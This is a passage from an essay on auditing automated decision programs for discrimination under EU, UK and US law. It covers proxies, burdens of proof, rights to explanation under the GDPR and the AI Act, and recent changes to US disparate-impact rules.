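The auditor should also test the score behind a decision. One program described earlier gave women four penalty points, although no final decision depended on sex. Weerts and colleagues expect that less favourable treatment by an algorithm will most likely take the form of a poorer score, depending on the score's consequences. If another company uses the same score with a different threshold, it could reject a woman for a job because of those four points.

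The law must also cover the decision. EU directives prohibit discrimination based on race or sex at work and in access to goods and services, but prohibit discrimination based on age, religion, disability or sexual orientation only at work. A bank that refuses a loan because of someone's age may break national law, but not these directives.

Discrimination law also allows some uses of protected attributes. EU law lets an employer in some cases justify treating people differently because of their age, and require an attribute that a job genuinely needs. In the US, Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as the system does not count being 62 or over against the applicant. A lender's program could therefore have age in every explanation of a decision and still comply.

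The unemployed woman has a weaker claim, because gender appears in only some of the explanations for her refusal. UK courts require only that the attribute had a significant influence on the decision, and being a woman was enough for the bank to refuse her. But a claim of direct discrimination also compares her with a man in the same circumstances, and the bank refuses unemployed men too. Her claim may therefore fail on that comparison even if she shows that her gender had a significant influence.

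Her file could still help an equality body, a public agency that enforces discrimination law. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian firm said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters. The CJEU held that this was direct discrimination even though nobody had identified a rejected applicant. An equality body might similarly argue that a bank's rule against lending to women is unlawful even if no employed woman has applied yet. However, the statement in *Feryn* was likely to deter applicants, whereas a secret rule in a program does not deter them.

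### Proxies that coincide with the attribute

Courts sometimes treat a rule as direct discrimination even if it never mentions a protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let anyone who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free at its pool. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The House of Lords ruled three to two that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners.

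The explanation test can miss this. Suppose the pool's program receives each visitor's sex, age and pension status but uses only pension status. Mr James has to pay, and the explanation for the decision is {below pension age}. Changing only his sex produces an impossible case, a 61-year-old woman below pension age, whom the program would also charge. If the auditor excludes impossible cases, nobody is left to compare him with. The decision is not proxy discrimination under Sonna and Grastien's definition either, because {below pension age} also covers women under 60.

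The auditor can solve the problem by replacing pension status with its legal definition. The program then admits women free from age 60 and men free from age 65. The explanation for Mr James's case becomes {man, 61}, and the decision depends on his sex.

Weerts and colleagues call this kind of case inherent direct discrimination. Under their framework, a claimant first has to show that a criterion is "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute, and then that the program's use of it led to someone being treated less favourably. The second step resembles the explanation test, in which the auditor changes the proxy and runs the program again.

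The main dispute is over how strong the link must be. UK courts require "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. The criterion need not disadvantage everyone with the attribute, so it did not matter that the pool's policy disfavoured only men aged 60 to 64.

The CJEU went further in *WABE* (2021), holding that a workplace ban on only large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief could be direct discrimination, although a ban on all visible signs was not. The narrower ban would affect people whose religion requires a head covering, for example. It would also stop someone from wearing a large political badge, so it does not correspond exactly to religion. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court refused to presume a direct link between a person's country of birth and their ethnic origin.

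Evidence of why a company used a criterion can matter more than whether the criterion exactly matches a protected group. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, where customers could not easily read them. The complainant, who ran a shop there, was not Roma. The CJEU held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin. An explanation such as {neighbourhood} could therefore support a direct discrimination claim if other evidence showed that the company had chosen the neighbourhood for such reasons.

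Weerts and colleagues conclude that the link in cases of inherent discrimination must be deterministic, not merely probable, though they acknowledge courts have never said this explicitly. They suggest asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected attribute. For example, Mr James would have reached pension age if he had been a woman. But courts do not treat every but-for cause as a reason. In *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened if she had been a man, but the tribunal found that the reason was the breakdown of the relationship and her sex was only part of the background.

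Statistics alone cannot settle whether a link is close enough. In the Adult census data, "husband" applies to 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" to 2,328 women and three men. Because of these four exceptions among 22,047 records, the link would fail a test that required a perfect match, even though the meaning of the words makes it obvious. In contrast, all 23 people from Laos are in the category for Asians and Pacific Islanders. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this link, because the sample is small and nationality does not determine ethnicity.

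A proxy can also combine several features. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, having attended it and being above a certain age together identify someone as a man, though attendance alone does not. Weerts and colleagues note that it is unclear how complicated a combination courts would accept. The auditor also risks false alarms, because a search through enough combinations will find some that match a group by chance.

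In the US, most scholars assume that leaving the protected attribute out of a model is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone chose the other features in order to discriminate. Grabowicz and colleagues show how this can turn one kind of discrimination into the other. They imagine loan officers who set interest rates by the formula

y = β₀ − x₁ − z

where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary, and z represents race and is higher for white applicants. In the simplest case, a model trained on these decisions without race, but with a measure x₂ of how wealthy the applicant's neighbourhood is, learns

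ŷ = β₀ − x₁ − r x₂

where r is the correlation between neighbourhood and race. The first formula depends on race and the second does not, so removing race produces a clean finding. A claimant would then probably have to argue disparate impact, and the lender could reply that the neighbourhood serves a business necessity. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that a company could make this claim about almost any feature that improves predictions.

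### Who can run the test, and who has to prove what

The bank can run the explanation test at any time, but a refused applicant usually can't. She would have to submit a second application with false details, which the bank might reject or treat as fraud. She also can't compute a group metric, because she has no access to the decisions about other people.

Under EU law, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant then has to prove that there was none. The UK has a similar rule. Two applications that differ only in sex but get different decisions should be enough to create this presumption, and a bank would struggle to rebut a result that anyone with access to the program could reproduce.

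Refusing to provide information can also count against a defendant. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a software engineer without an interview or an explanation. The CJEU held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a court could take into account the company's refusal to disclose anything. In *Danfoss* (1989), the CJEU held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. A company may therefore have to explain its program when a group metric shows a disparity.

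Under US law, the burden of proving disparate treatment generally stays with the claimant. In a disparate impact case under Title VII, the employee first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employee who shows that the parts of the employer's decision process can't be separated can challenge the process as a whole. Explanations can help identify the practice, but the employee needs group data to start the case.

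In the EU, equality bodies may eventually be able to run the test themselves. Article 77 of the AI Act lets them obtain documents about high-risk systems through the authority that supervises the market. If the documents are not enough, the bodies can ask that authority to organise technical tests. The 2026 Digital Omnibus amended the Act and strengthened their access to documents, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. But companies do not have to produce most of the documents for high-risk systems until December 2027.

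The two methods also raise different privacy problems. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. An auditor can often run the explanation test on invented applicants, so a company would find it hard to justify using real people's ethnicity for it. The company would have a much better case for using that data to compare approval rates between ethnic groups. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the permission now extends beyond high-risk systems, but that the article does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

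In the US, Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, except for certain loans such as mortgages. A lender may therefore have to estimate each customer's race or sex before it can calculate a disparity. The explanation test doesn't need these estimates, but a lender that never collects applicants' sex probably has no field for it in its program to test.

### What the bank has to tell the applicant

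The unemployed woman could learn more by asking the bank for an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. In that case, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating.

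The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Mondaq reports that a complex formula or algorithm would not be enough. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or authority, which decides how much the customer may see. A court-appointed expert might therefore be able to run the test even if the customer cannot.

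If the bank gave only {unemployed} as its explanation, the woman could hardly challenge its rule against women, because she would not know about it. That explanation seems to fall short of the court's standard, although the ruling does not require a company to list every minimal sufficient explanation.

The judgment also suggests that it may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a contrastive explanation. The unemployed woman's only contrastive explanation includes her gender, so such an answer would reveal the role of gender in the decision. Other applicants, such as Robin, have several contrastive explanations, and a company could choose one that leaves out the protected attribute.

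US credit law requires less than a sufficient explanation. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. A minimal sufficient explanation can be much longer, so a notice can comply with the law and still list too few facts to guarantee the decision. The absence of a protected attribute from the notice is therefore weak evidence that the decision did not depend on it.

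Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right to explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring, university admissions and credit scoring. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, argue that this right is somewhat broader than the GDPR's because it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It still requires only the main elements, not a complete list of explanations.

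It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that defines high-risk systems is in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which the Omnibus postponed until 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, concludes more generally that rights and obligations concerning high-risk systems in employment do not apply until December 2027.

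Another amended provision supports the later date. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly after that point, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private bank that keeps its current program unchanged might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86. For now, applicants are safer relying on the GDPR. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

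### US law since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to begin repealing the rules behind them. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funding. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion against the federal hiring guidelines continued this policy. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so employees can still sue.

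For an employer concerned mainly about federal investigations, these changes make the explanation test more valuable relative to group metrics. The test also treats all groups alike, as disparate treatment law does. In *Ames* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. An employer whose language model favours résumés with women's names could therefore face claims from men.

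Title VII also limits how employers can respond to a disparity. Since 1991, it has prohibited them from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests because of race or sex. An employer can use group metrics to find a gap, but closing it by adding points to women's test scores makes decisions depend on sex and breaks this rule.

Credit rules have moved in the same direction. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending Regulation B to no longer recognise disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The proposal would still prohibit lenders from using neutral criteria as intentional proxies. The bank that requires unbroken employment would then not have to justify the gap between men and women under that Act unless it had chosen the rule to disadvantage women. Group metrics would remain relevant to mortgages, because the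 Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows why group metrics still matter in private lawsuits. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed him to pursue disparate-impact claims on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, it let the age claim proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

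An explanation test that found no use of age would not defeat that claim. Workday's software could disadvantage older applicants without receiving their age, for example by using the year they graduated. The claimants need to compare outcomes by age, and explanations could then help them find the features responsible. Suing the software's maker may also give them access to evidence that no single employer has, since the maker can hold both the model and records from many employers.

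Group metrics also remain relevant under state law. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI defined algorithmic discrimination to include both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact, so companies would have needed both explanations and group metrics under that text. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes, and a federal executive order of December 2025 criticised it by name, so companies need to check which version applies to a decision. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, also cover disparate impact and make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant to its defence.

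Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The same law forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. A rejection whose only explanation is {zip code} could therefore be evidence against an Illinois employer, even though the rejection passes the ordinary explanation test.
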